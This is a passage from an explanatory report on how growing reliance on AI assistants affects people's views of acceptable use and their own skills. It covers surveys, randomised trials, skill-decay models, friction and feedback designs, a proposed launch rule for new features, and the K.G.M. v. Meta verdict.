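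Some people gave in to pressure to use AI without changing their opinion of it. One painter said in 2024 that he had "no choice" because his colleagues were already using AI, and that he still believed his own work looked better. Self-perception theory would predict this for someone with firm views and an obvious outside reason for his behaviour. Anyone who saw only his work habits would have wrongly concluded that his opinion had changed.

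Concern about copyright grew alongside general acceptance, so the painters could welcome the tool and still object to how companies had built it. In 2025 some also set new limits. Two said they would use AI only for early ideas or reference images. Another sketched by hand, let AI add the colour, and then corrected and finished the picture manually. A fourth always kept some part, such as a character's face, entirely her own. Unlike the refusals of 2022, the painters chose these limits after years of experience with the tools.

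With so few participants, the averages describe this group, not painters in general. The quotations also call for some caution, because one is dated 2025 but comes from a painter the paper lists as having left after 2022.

### Limits that depend on the task

Two recent surveys show in more detail which uses of AI people find acceptable. Each questioned people only once, so neither can show whether anyone's views changed.

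Angelini and Lyrvall (2026), in *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, analysed answers from 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries, collected in May and June 2025. The students rated how comfortable they were with using AI for five research activities. A statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar answers found four:

- 44% were fairly comfortable using AI to track and summarise scientific literature, but much less so for writing articles, collecting and analysing data, or designing experiments.
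- 34% were uncomfortable with all five.
- 16% were comfortable with all five.
- 7% mostly answered "don't know".

More than half of the PhD students surveyed used AI for their research at least weekly, yet the largest group still wanted to keep it away from the work most closely tied to their own contribution. Frequent users were less likely to be uncomfortable with every use of it. They may have relaxed as they used it, or they may have used it more because they had fewer objections to begin with. Students in the first two years of their PhDs did not differ clearly from later ones. Angelini and Lyrvall point out that the survey measured whether students were comfortable with AI use, not whether they thought it was legitimate. A student might be uncomfortable because she expects AI to make errors, even if she thinks using it is acceptable.

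*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* deals with this problem better, because its main question was how much of a task people would want AI to do if it could do all of it. The 289 American adults surveyed answered on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all) for one task in each of nine areas of life. The tasks came from a list of 45. The average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People wanted AI to do the entire task in 25% of answers about communication, and none of it in 32% of answers about mental health.

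People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who had not. The difference was 0.16 points after the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. Using AI may make people more accepting of it, but it is equally possible that people first use AI where they have no objection. The difference is also small compared with the gap between travel and mental health, which is more than five times as large, so the kind of task seems to matter much more than whether someone has tried AI for it.

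Many respondents also wanted to split a task with AI rather than hand it all over or do it all themselves. One wanted AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Hanna, for example, might want a chatbot to write all her emails to caterers but only help her think about her sister.

### The effect of a course policy

Institutions can change how people use AI faster than familiarity does. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (Shakil, Denny and colleagues, 2027) analysed 1,894 survey responses from three successive groups of first-year computing students at the University of Auckland. Each group wrote two short essays on ethical questions. In 2024 and 2025, students could choose whether to use AI, as long as they disclosed it. In 2026, the course told them to write a complete draft themselves and then ask an AI tool to refine it.

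| Students who used AI | 2024 (optional) | 2025 (optional) | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay | 59% | 64% | 93% |
| Second essay | 69% | 68% | 93% |

Neither change between 2024 and 2025 was statistically significant, even though chatbots were improving and becoming more familiar. The new policy then raised use by 25 to 29 percentage points, but it also narrowed what students used AI for. For the first essay, the share of AI users who used it for brainstorming fell from 47% to 15%, while the share who used it for grammar and style rose from 61% to 91%.

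The 93% partly measures obedience, since the question about AI use counted the refining step that the course had asked for, and it doesn't directly measure approval. A third of students had chosen not to use AI when they were allowed to, and some of them may have followed the new instructions while still thinking it better to write without help. The share of users who trusted AI's output stayed at 22% from 2025 to 2026. But the policy made AI use nearly universal in the course, and the research on common practice suggests this could make students more likely to think others approve of it.

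Rules work less well when people don't share the view behind them. *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that honour codes worked mainly when shared norms supported them, and less through formal penalties alone. Shared norms are hard to find on AI use. *Same Rules, Mixed Messages* (2026) found that students, teaching assistants and instructors in computing courses disagreed considerably about what counts as a violation, though it included few instructors.

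Instructors often tell students to treat AI as they would a classmate. This advice may add to the confusion, because instructors may intend a stricter limit than students have in mind. In *When Does It Become Cheating?* (2026), computing students who judged 13 scenarios often called help from a classmate or teaching assistant "serious cheating" but more often called help from AI "trivial cheating".

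### How to test the effect of design

None of these studies gave people different versions of an AI product and then asked which uses they thought were acceptable. The experiment with Agnes AI's warm and neutral personas varied the product, but it measured what people did with the assistant, not which uses they approved of.

A suitable experiment would be a six-month A/B test on new users of a general assistant, with before-and-after questions like those of Deutchman and colleagues. A random half would receive unprompted offers of help with new kinds of task. A random half, chosen independently, would see true statements about how many other people use AI for those tasks. Comparing the four resulting versions of the product would separate the effect of making a new use easy from the effect of presenting it as normal.

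Before the trial, and again after one, three and six months, the researchers would ask participants about some 20 tasks, including several that the assistant never suggests. For each task, they would ask how well AI would do it, how many people use AI for it, whether most people would approve of that use, and whether the participant thinks it is right. They should ask these questions outside the product and follow up people who stop using it, since those who found the assistant's offers objectionable may be the first to leave.

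The effect of the offers on approval would be:

effect = (after − before, with offers) − (after − before, without offers)

Suppose approval of asking AI about a family dispute rises from 30 to 44 points out of 100 among people who receive offers, and from 30 to 38 among those who don't. The offers would account for 6 points of the 14-point rise, and the other 8 would have come from ordinary use, friends, news and anything else both groups experienced.

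Detecting an effect of that sort takes many more people than most of the repeated surveys had. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is:

n = 16 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of individual changes and d is the smallest effect worth detecting. If s is 25 points and d is 3 points, each group needs about 1,100 people. Each of the two comparisons splits the whole sample in half, so 2,200 people would be enough for both. If a third drop out, the study would need about 3,300 at the start.

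The question about capability would help to explain any change in approval. If approval rose mainly among people who had also come to think that AI does the task well, the offers may have helped them discover something useful, and the researchers could check whether AI does in fact do the task well. If approval rose just as much among people whose opinion of AI's ability had not improved, learning what the tool can do would be a poor explanation. At the end of the study, the researchers could stop the offers for a random half of the people who had received them and repeat the questions two months later to see whether the new views last without the offers.

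## What does wider reliance do to people's own abilities?

Getting answers from AI can make people worse at doing the same kind of task alone, at least straight afterwards. In three randomised trials, people who lost an AI assistant solved fewer problems than people who had never had one, and in two of the trials they gave up significantly more often. The evidence about months or years of use is weaker. None of the studies described here tested whether a product tuned for engagement does more harm than one that is merely useful.

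### What a person gains and gives up

Handing a task to AI saves effort and often improves the result, but it also takes away practice. The lost practice doesn't matter for a task that comes up once, like translating a menu on holiday. If the task comes up every week, slower work later can cancel out some of the time saved now. Whether this leads to the feedback loop that Eliav proposed depends on how fast the skill fades.

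A small model with invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose Hanna has 100 pieces of writing to do in every two-month period. Each takes her two minutes with the chatbot and A minutes alone, where A starts at 5. She uses the chatbot whenever the time saved, A − 2, is more than the perceived cost of using it. That cost, also in minutes, covers the bother of explaining the task, the risk of a mistake and any unease about asking. It is low for a note to a caterer and high for a letter of condolence. If the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes, every minute saved makes ten more pieces worth handing over:

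pieces handed over = 10 × (A − 2), up to a maximum of 100

The more she hands over, the longer she takes alone in the next period:

next A = 5 + k × (pieces handed over ÷ 10)

Here k is the number of minutes by which her writing slows for every ten pieces she hands over.

| Period | Minutes alone (k = 0.5) | Pieces handed over (k = 0.5) | Minutes alone (k = 1.5) | Pieces handed over (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
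| 1 | 5.0 | 30 | 5.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 45 | 9.5 | 75 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 53 | 16.3 | 100 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 56 | 20.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 58 | 20.0 | 100 |

If her skill fades slowly, her reliance settles at 60 pieces and she can still write one alone in eight minutes. If it fades quickly, she hands over everything by the third period and ends up needing twenty minutes to write a piece alone, as she did on the morning of the outage. When k is below 0.7, the time saved levels off at 3 ÷ (1 − k) minutes, which is less than the highest perceived cost, so she still writes some pieces herself. When k is 0.7 or above, her reliance grows until she hands over everything.

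Using the chatbot could also make her a faster writer, if she learned from reading good drafts. In that case, k would be negative. At k = −0.5, she would settle at 20 pieces and take only four minutes to write one alone.

A product's design can change how long asking the chatbot seems to take. Suppose k is 0.5 and a new button makes asking seem a minute quicker for every piece. Hanna immediately hands over ten more pieces, but as her own writing slows, the long-run total rises by twenty, from 60 to 80. Making the chatbot a minute faster would have the same effect, so in this model a useful improvement and a feature that only makes asking feel easier lead to the same reliance and the same loss of skill.

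In the model, all her writing draws on a single skill, which fades and recovers within one period. The model's results depend heavily on k, which would have to come from experiments.

### Models with a tipping point

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, analyse a more general version in which people rely on AI more when it does better than they do. In their equations, θ is the person's skill and a is the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and p is the share of tasks the person delegates:

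change in skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in reliance = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Doing tasks alone raises a person's skill, and delegating them lowers it. The parameter Δ sets how strongly skill decays. Reliance rises when the person's expected error, (1 − θ)², is larger than the AI's, and falls when it is smaller. The parameter κ sets how fast reliance adjusts.

If a person always delegates the same share of tasks, p, their skill settles at a single level, (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, someone who delegates half their tasks ends up with a skill of one third. When reliance can change, the person settles into one of two stable outcomes, either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything.

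Whether a person ends up skilled or unskilled depends on where they start. Suppose Δ is 2 and two colleagues both have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's. Their tipping point is delegating a third of their tasks. If one starts by delegating 30% and the other 40%, the first ends up fully skilled and the second loses the skill completely. A better AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely, because more starting points lead to it. The person may also do better for some time than they would have without AI, and then do worse. Huang and Vishnoi point out that none of this requires a company with bad incentives.

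*The enrichment paradox* (2026) also finds two stable outcomes, in a model where people delegate more when others around them do. But the outcomes are extreme partly because of the models' assumptions. In Huang and Vishnoi's main model, someone who delegates everything eventually loses all skill, and someone whose skill stays above the AI's eventually stops using it. Hanna took twenty minutes to write her email, but she had not lost the skill entirely.

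Researchers have proposed the loop more often than they have observed it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarises a survey of 299 science and technology students by Choudhuri and colleagues, who propose a similar loop. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) built another mathematical model of decline in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but accept that existing studies do not establish a persistent loss after people stop using AI.

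### Three trials that took the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Participants worked through problems, and a randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant had been given every problem, and in the fractions experiments the solutions too, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

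| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the group with it, so the group without AI lost many of its weakest members and the other group did not.

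The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared, and the exclusion rates were then about equal. The gap shrank to 6 points, which is a better estimate of the effect on fractions. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Skipped problems counted as wrong, so skipping accounts for part of the 6-point gap. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 79% and the others 83%.

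How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, close to the 77% solved by the group without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, and Liu and colleagues warn that these differences may not be causal. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89%. Since they and the group without AI had both worked alone, a difference in ability or motivation is a likely explanation for the gap between them, and the same could be true of the people who asked for hints. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but it consisted of only three easy problems.

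The trials also don't show that people lost a skill they already had. In the second experiment, the group without AI did eleven problems alone just before the final test, while many people in the AI group copied answers. Missing that practice could explain the gap. Those who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest, while the group without AI stayed level. But the final problems were harder, so those who asked for answers may have scored lower without losing any ability, while practice kept the other group's scores up. This makes the results more relevant to someone learning a skill than to Hanna, who had written emails for years before she used a chatbot.

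Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. Hanna might try harder with a caterer waiting.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons people gave up. One is that AI changes how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels harder. In the small model, this would have the same effect as a loss of skill. If Hanna is used to two-minute emails, five minutes may feel too long even though she writes as well as ever. The other is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out what they can do.

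Participants took the final test immediately, so the trials can't show whether the effects last even a few hours. Liu and colleagues cite two other trials of learning in courses. High-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor partly prevented this. Undergraduates who used AI for coursework had lasting deficits.

### Longer use at school and at work

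*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, summarises an observational analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them. They also did worse on later supervised questions, which is better evidence of a real loss of learning than a poor score on a test taken minutes later. But no one assigned students to use ChatGPT, and other things about their schooling may have changed over the same years.

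Doctors are a closer parallel to Hanna because they already had the skill. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera. Regular use of AI was associated with a fall in the rate at which they detected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could have contributed, but it is still some evidence that people can get worse at a task they have done for years.

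### The MIT essay study

The best-known study in this debate, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is much less informative about lasting effects. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write short essays in three sessions. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. Participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG).

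The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote alone still had weaker connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpreted as a sign of lower engagement.

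Much of this is weak evidence about ability. People who paste in sentences a chatbot wrote will naturally find them harder to quote. Kosmyna told Nature, in an article republished by Scientific American as *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (2025), that stronger connectivity isn't necessarily better, since it can also mean someone is thinking inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed. She added that the study couldn't show whether habitual use changes people's thinking in the long term.

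Only the fourth session tested what happened when people lost the chatbot, and the neuroscientist Adam Green raised a simpler possible explanation for its result in Scientific American. Participants were returning to a topic they had already written about, so the task may have demanded less of them. Green also noted that people who switched from no tools to ChatGPT had more brain connectivity than before, the opposite of what one might expect if using a chatbot simply reduces mental effort.

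In a more detailed critique, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining how they chose them, and it isn't clear how fully they corrected for the number of tests. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group with no tools. The original paper also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

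Stanković and colleagues point out that the search-engine group could quote their essays about as well as people who had used no tools. If relying on any outside help weakened memory, that group should have done worse too. The difference probably came from whether people wrote the sentences themselves.

### How much people use AI, and for what

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that more frequent users of AI tools had lower critical-thinking scores. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for part of the link. These results could mean that AI use weakens thinking, or that people who dislike hard thinking choose to use AI more. A third factor, such as age, could also affect both. Younger participants depended more on AI and scored lower, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

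The connection between AI use and thinking could largely reflect education, if education also influences how much people use AI. *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a table that had mistakenly duplicated another one, and noted that the conclusions were unaffected. The new table's figures imply that education level explains more than four fifths of the differences between people on a related measure, "deep thinking activities", which is extraordinarily high for a survey.

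Counting how often people use AI can also miss what they give up. In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) asked 97 university students to combine two opposing texts into an essay, with a chatbot available. They classified each request by whether the student directed the work (such as by asking if they had understood a text correctly) or left it all to the chatbot (such as by asking for a 300-word synthesis). They also classified requests by whether they concerned a detail or the whole text.

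| Group | Students | Average requests | Requests directed by the student | Share of essay the student wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| Full offloading | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Comprehension offloading | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Strategic offloading | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |

The other 12 students didn't use the chatbot. The strategic group sent more than twice as many requests as the full-offloading group, but they more often decided how the chatbot should organise or change the text. A company counting messages would see this group as the most reliant, even though they may have done more of the thinking. But they wrote much less of the essay themselves, so they may have practised planning while losing practice at writing sentences.

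Poquet and colleagues didn't measure what the students learned, so the study can't show which group lost more. It does show why the number of messages is a poor measure of lost practice. Hanna gets less practice from sending one message asking for a finished email than from sending six about a draft she wrote herself.

### What search engines did to memory

Concern that computers weaken people's abilities is older than chatbots. In 2011, the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published experiments on what became known as the "Google effect". In one, people typed facts into a computer, and those who thought it would erase the facts remembered them better than those who thought it would save them. Gerlich summarises the research as showing that people tend to remember where to find information rather than the information itself.

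Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. In 2018, a large project to replicate social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* repeated the one suggesting that difficult questions make people think of computers, and did not find the effect. That failure doesn't directly concern the experiment on saved facts. Later work by Schooler and Storm found that people remembered saved information less well, but only if they believed the computer would save it reliably.

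When a dependable record exists, making less effort to remember a fact looks more like a sensible choice than a decline. The experiments concern individual facts that people made less effort to learn, not a general weakening of memory, so they are a limited guide to what happens when someone stops writing or comparing quotes. However, Poquet and colleagues cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overestimate their own knowledge. Someone who makes the same mistake with a chatbot may not notice a loss of skill until the service goes down.

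### Having AI and having an engaging product

The trials by Liu and colleagues varied whether people had access to AI, and the MIT study varied which tool they used. The studies by Gerlich and by Poquet and colleagues only observed how people used AI. None of these studies varied an engagement feature, such as flattery, notifications or proactive offers, so they can't show how much such features add to any loss of ability, even if access to AI causes one.

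The assistant in the three trials could give a complete answer in one message, so it wasn't engaging in the sense of keeping people talking. A company that charges a flat subscription has reason to provide such answers. People who asked for hints, which can take more messages, seemed to lose the least. A product that aims to finish tasks quickly could therefore reduce practice more than one that prolongs conversations. Engagement features would damage skills most if, like the button in the small model, they led people to hand over tasks they would otherwise have done themselves.

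### When losing a skill does little harm

Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at arithmetic. By the same reasoning, much delegation to AI is harmless, and worrying about each lost skill treats the skill as the goal rather than as a way to get something done.

Chin and colleagues make this argument more precise by defining control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that people have goals at different levels. Losing control at a lower level need not affect the higher ones. Hanna's larger goal is to feed her guests. If the chatbot writes to the caterer and lunch arrives, she has achieved that goal even though she now writes more slowly.

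Two conditions would make a lost skill matter little: the tool is reliable, and the person seldom needs the skill without it. The second can be put in numbers. Let s be the minutes Hanna saves each time the chatbot works, compared with how fast she would be if she had kept practising. Let l be the extra minutes she loses each time she has to work alone, and u the share of occasions when that happens. Delegating saves time overall if:

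u < s / (s + l)

In Hanna's case, s is 3 minutes and l is 15, so she saves time overall if she has to write fewer than one in six emails alone. If she has to write one in a hundred alone, she saves 297 minutes on the other 99 and loses 15 on that one. If she has to write one in five alone, then over a hundred emails she saves 240 minutes on 80 and loses 300 on the other 20.

This calculation leaves out the tool's mistakes. Even when an imperfect tool is available, its user needs enough skill to check its work. Hanna can probably tell whether an email is right even if she has become slow at writing one. But if she stops comparing caterers' quotes herself, she may eventually fail to notice that the chatbot has missed a delivery charge. Delegating is safest when checking an answer takes much less skill than producing it.

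In reply to the calculator argument, Liu and colleagues argue that a skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. An adult may never need to add fractions by hand, but a child who hasn't understood fractions will struggle with algebra. So an adult who hands over a skill they have mastered is in a different position from a student who never acquires it.

Di Santi and Florida propose a stricter rule, that AI should improve joint performance without reducing what people can do alone. That seems too demanding as a general standard, because calculators would fail it. The rule makes more sense for a surgeon, whose patients may depend on the skill when a machine fails, or for someone who enjoys writing and would be sorry to lose the ability.

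The calculator argument also covers only one skill at a time. The studies described here mostly measured a single kind of task, so they offer little evidence about losing practice in several at once. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* to show how small losses can add up. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Hanna might lose little by letting the chatbot write her emails while she still argues with suppliers on the phone, because both tasks require her to put a case into words. If an agent takes over the phone calls too, she may get very little practice at it.

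## What can designers and regulators do about unwanted reliance?

Designers can show people how much they delegate to AI, make it a little harder to delegate a whole task, and test how a new feature affects people's skills before launching it. There is little evidence that any of this works, though one experiment in 2026 had encouraging results. Regulators have acted mainly to protect children from companion chatbots and social media feeds. Their rules barely affect adults who delegate more and more tasks to a general assistant.

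### Feedback on what people hand over

Maier and colleagues tested two remedies in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. One group practised alone, and the other four had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only on request.

Two of those four groups read a short comment after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and pointed out something to notice about their understanding. It did not advise them to ask for less help. One of these groups and one of the other two earned points based on how much help they took. A correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 after an intermediate result, and 1 after a request for the full answer.

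| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. The points had no significant effect on either.

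Both effects of feedback are fragile. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, both results would have narrowly missed significance. The final test also came straight after practice, so the benefit might not last. People who got feedback did only about as well as those who had practised without AI.

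Feedback might work by making people less likely to keep asking for full answers after the first one. A similar share of people asked for at least one full answer with feedback (38%) and with the assistant only (39%). But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next one too 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback. The points made people use the assistant less overall, but when they used it, they still asked for the full answer on 63% of problems, compared with 51% in the group that got only feedback.

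Having the assistant did not significantly lower test scores in this experiment, unlike in the trials by Liu and colleagues. Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask explicitly for a full answer. If so, a very small obstacle may prevent much of the harm, although the two sets of trials differed in other ways.

The participants were practising a skill for a test, whereas Hanna wants her emails sent. Maier and colleagues accept that a complete answer is the right response when someone only wants a task finished. Feedback would be more useful to her if she had said she wanted to stay good at writing. At the end of a month, her chatbot could then mention that she had asked for 38 finished emails and drafted two herself, and offer to comment on her next draft.

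### Six kinds of friction

*Friction* is a deliberate step that slows, limits or redirects use. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six kinds of friction. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one with each of six chatbots modified to add a different friction. Participants rated how strongly they felt each paragraph was their own, from 1 to 5. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.0.

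| Version | What changed | Rise in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | Requests needed at least 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the request | 1.9 |
| User Echo | Users drafted their own answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Users had to hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Users could reveal the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.2 |
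| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence long | 1.4 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.3 |
| Writing alone | No chatbot | 2.7 |

All six frictions increased workload and time as well as ownership. People took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about 3 minutes more with the one that only asked questions, and 3.4 minutes more with the one that required long requests. Writing a short paragraph with any of the frictions also took longer on average than writing one without AI.

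Participants later recalled about 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot, 78% of what they had written with the questioning one, and 88% of what they had written alone. This suggests that they did more of the thinking themselves with the questioning chatbot than with the ordinary one. But better recall doesn't necessarily mean better writing skills, and the study didn't test whether friction improved anyone's later writing.

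When the chatbot's replies were limited to one sentence, people sent an average of 6.0 messages per task, compared with 2.1 to the ordinary chatbot. A company that tracked messages could badly misread this as a large gain in engagement, when the design had made people do more of their own writing.

Some participants got round the rules. One padded requests with long strings of repeated letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. For them, the friction added typing but no extra thought. Chen and Gero conclude that friction works best when the extra effort goes into forming or understanding the answer rather than getting to it.

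### Reminders, study modes and personal decisions

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders during long ChatGPT sessions, asking users whether it was a good time for a break. The company published no results with the announcement. Chen and Gero cite research in which friction on social media and phones reduced mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. That is some reason to expect reminders to help users of companion apps, who can talk for hours, though they would not help Hanna, whose sessions last a few minutes.

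The same announcement described a change that could affect Hanna more. If someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, OpenAI wrote, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer. Hanna would then get questions about her sister and the loan instead of a verdict. She would make more of the decision herself, but she might also enjoy the conversation and bring her next family problem to the chatbot sooner. OpenAI gave no evidence on either possibility. The closest test is of Chen and Gero's questioning chatbot, which greatly increased participants' sense of ownership over short paragraphs on topics like nuclear power, but nobody in that study had a real decision to make.

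Study modes such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode take a similar approach, favouring guiding questions over finished answers. The best evidence for them is indirect and comes from the school maths trial, in which a tutor version of GPT-4 prevented much of the learning loss caused by the unrestricted version. Maier and colleagues cite other research which found that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system, and that students may bypass the restrictions when an ordinary assistant is available.

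Users also have to switch on a study mode themselves. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, participants with less confidence in their own ability asked for full answers more often. If students in general behave the same way, those who would gain most from a study mode may be the least likely to switch it on.

### What to measure besides return visits

A company that judges these remedies by its return rate may reject the ones that work, because someone who relies less on a chatbot may also open it less. It could add four other measures:

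- *Goals met.* A few days after Hanna asks for help with a complaint, the company could ask whether the complaint succeeded.
- *Later regret.* After some months, it could show her a few of the tasks she handed over and ask whether she wishes she had done any of them herself.
- *Unaided performance.* It could pay a random sample of users to do a short task without AI when they join and again later.
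- *Results without the feature.* It could withhold a feature from a random group and compare all of the above.

Regret is an imperfect measure because using the product may change what people regret. The company could partly solve this by asking new users which skills they want to keep, then judging the product by whether they keep them.

### A test with a rule for launching

Suppose the company behind Hanna's chatbot wants it to offer, unprompted, to help with new kinds of task. The company recruits 12,000 new users and shows the offers to a random half of them for six months. At the end it surveys everyone, including people who have stopped using the chatbot, and 5,000 in each half reply.

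At sign-up, the company also picks people at random from those who said they wanted to stay good at writing. It pays them to write an email without AI at the start and again at the end. Outside markers, who don't know who saw the offers, score the emails out of 100. In each half, 1,000 people finish both tests.

Before the trial starts, the company commits to launching the offers only if:

1. more people say they got what they needed;
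2. the share who regret handing over a task rises by less than 2 percentage points;
3. unaided writing scores fall by less than 2 points more with offers than without.

Each condition must hold across the whole 95% range, which is roughly the set of true differences that fit the data. For the writing scores, the range extends on either side of the measured difference by:

margin = 1.96 × s × √(2/n)

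Here s is the standard deviation of individual changes and n is the number of people tested in each half. If s is 12 points and n is 1,000, the margin is about 1.05 points. The invented results are:

| Result after six months | Without offers | With offers | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot in the final week | 60% | 63% | +3.0 (+1.3 to +4.7) |
| Got what they needed | 78% | 80% | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.6) |
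| Regretted handing over a task | 10% | 10.5% | +0.5 (−0.7 to +1.7) |
| Change in unaided writing score | −1.0 | −2.4 | −1.4 (−2.5 to −0.3) |

A company that looked only at return visits would launch the offers, but under this rule it would not, because the loss of skill could be as large as 2.5 points. The best estimate of the loss, 1.4 points, is within the limit, so the company could reasonably run a larger trial. If that trial tested 4,000 people in each half and found the same average result, the range would narrow to between −1.9 and −0.9, and the offers would pass. The company could also leave the offers off by default.

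The 2-point limit can't be derived from statistics alone, because it depends on a judgement about how much skill is worth giving up for a more useful product. A company could also make the rule easy to pass by choosing a writing task that nobody gets worse at. An outside auditor could help by approving the tasks and limits in advance.

Testing features one at a time can miss losses that add up. If ten features each lower writing scores by 0.3 points, a trial of this size would probably not detect any of the losses. But if the company also withheld all ten features from a small group of users for a year or two, that group would score 3 points higher than everyone else, assuming the effects add together.

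### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Lawsuits can give companies a reason to run such tests. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided K.G.M. v. Meta, the first case of its kind to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

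The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours, as Fortune (2026) reported, and found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions about Instagram, and the jury answered yes to all of them:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating it?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff?
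3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that the design or operation was likely to be dangerous to a minor who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in the harm?

None of these questions is about whether Instagram is addictive, so the verdict doesn't settle the scientific dispute about addiction. The jury also found that the companies had acted with malice, which allowed it to consider punitive damages.

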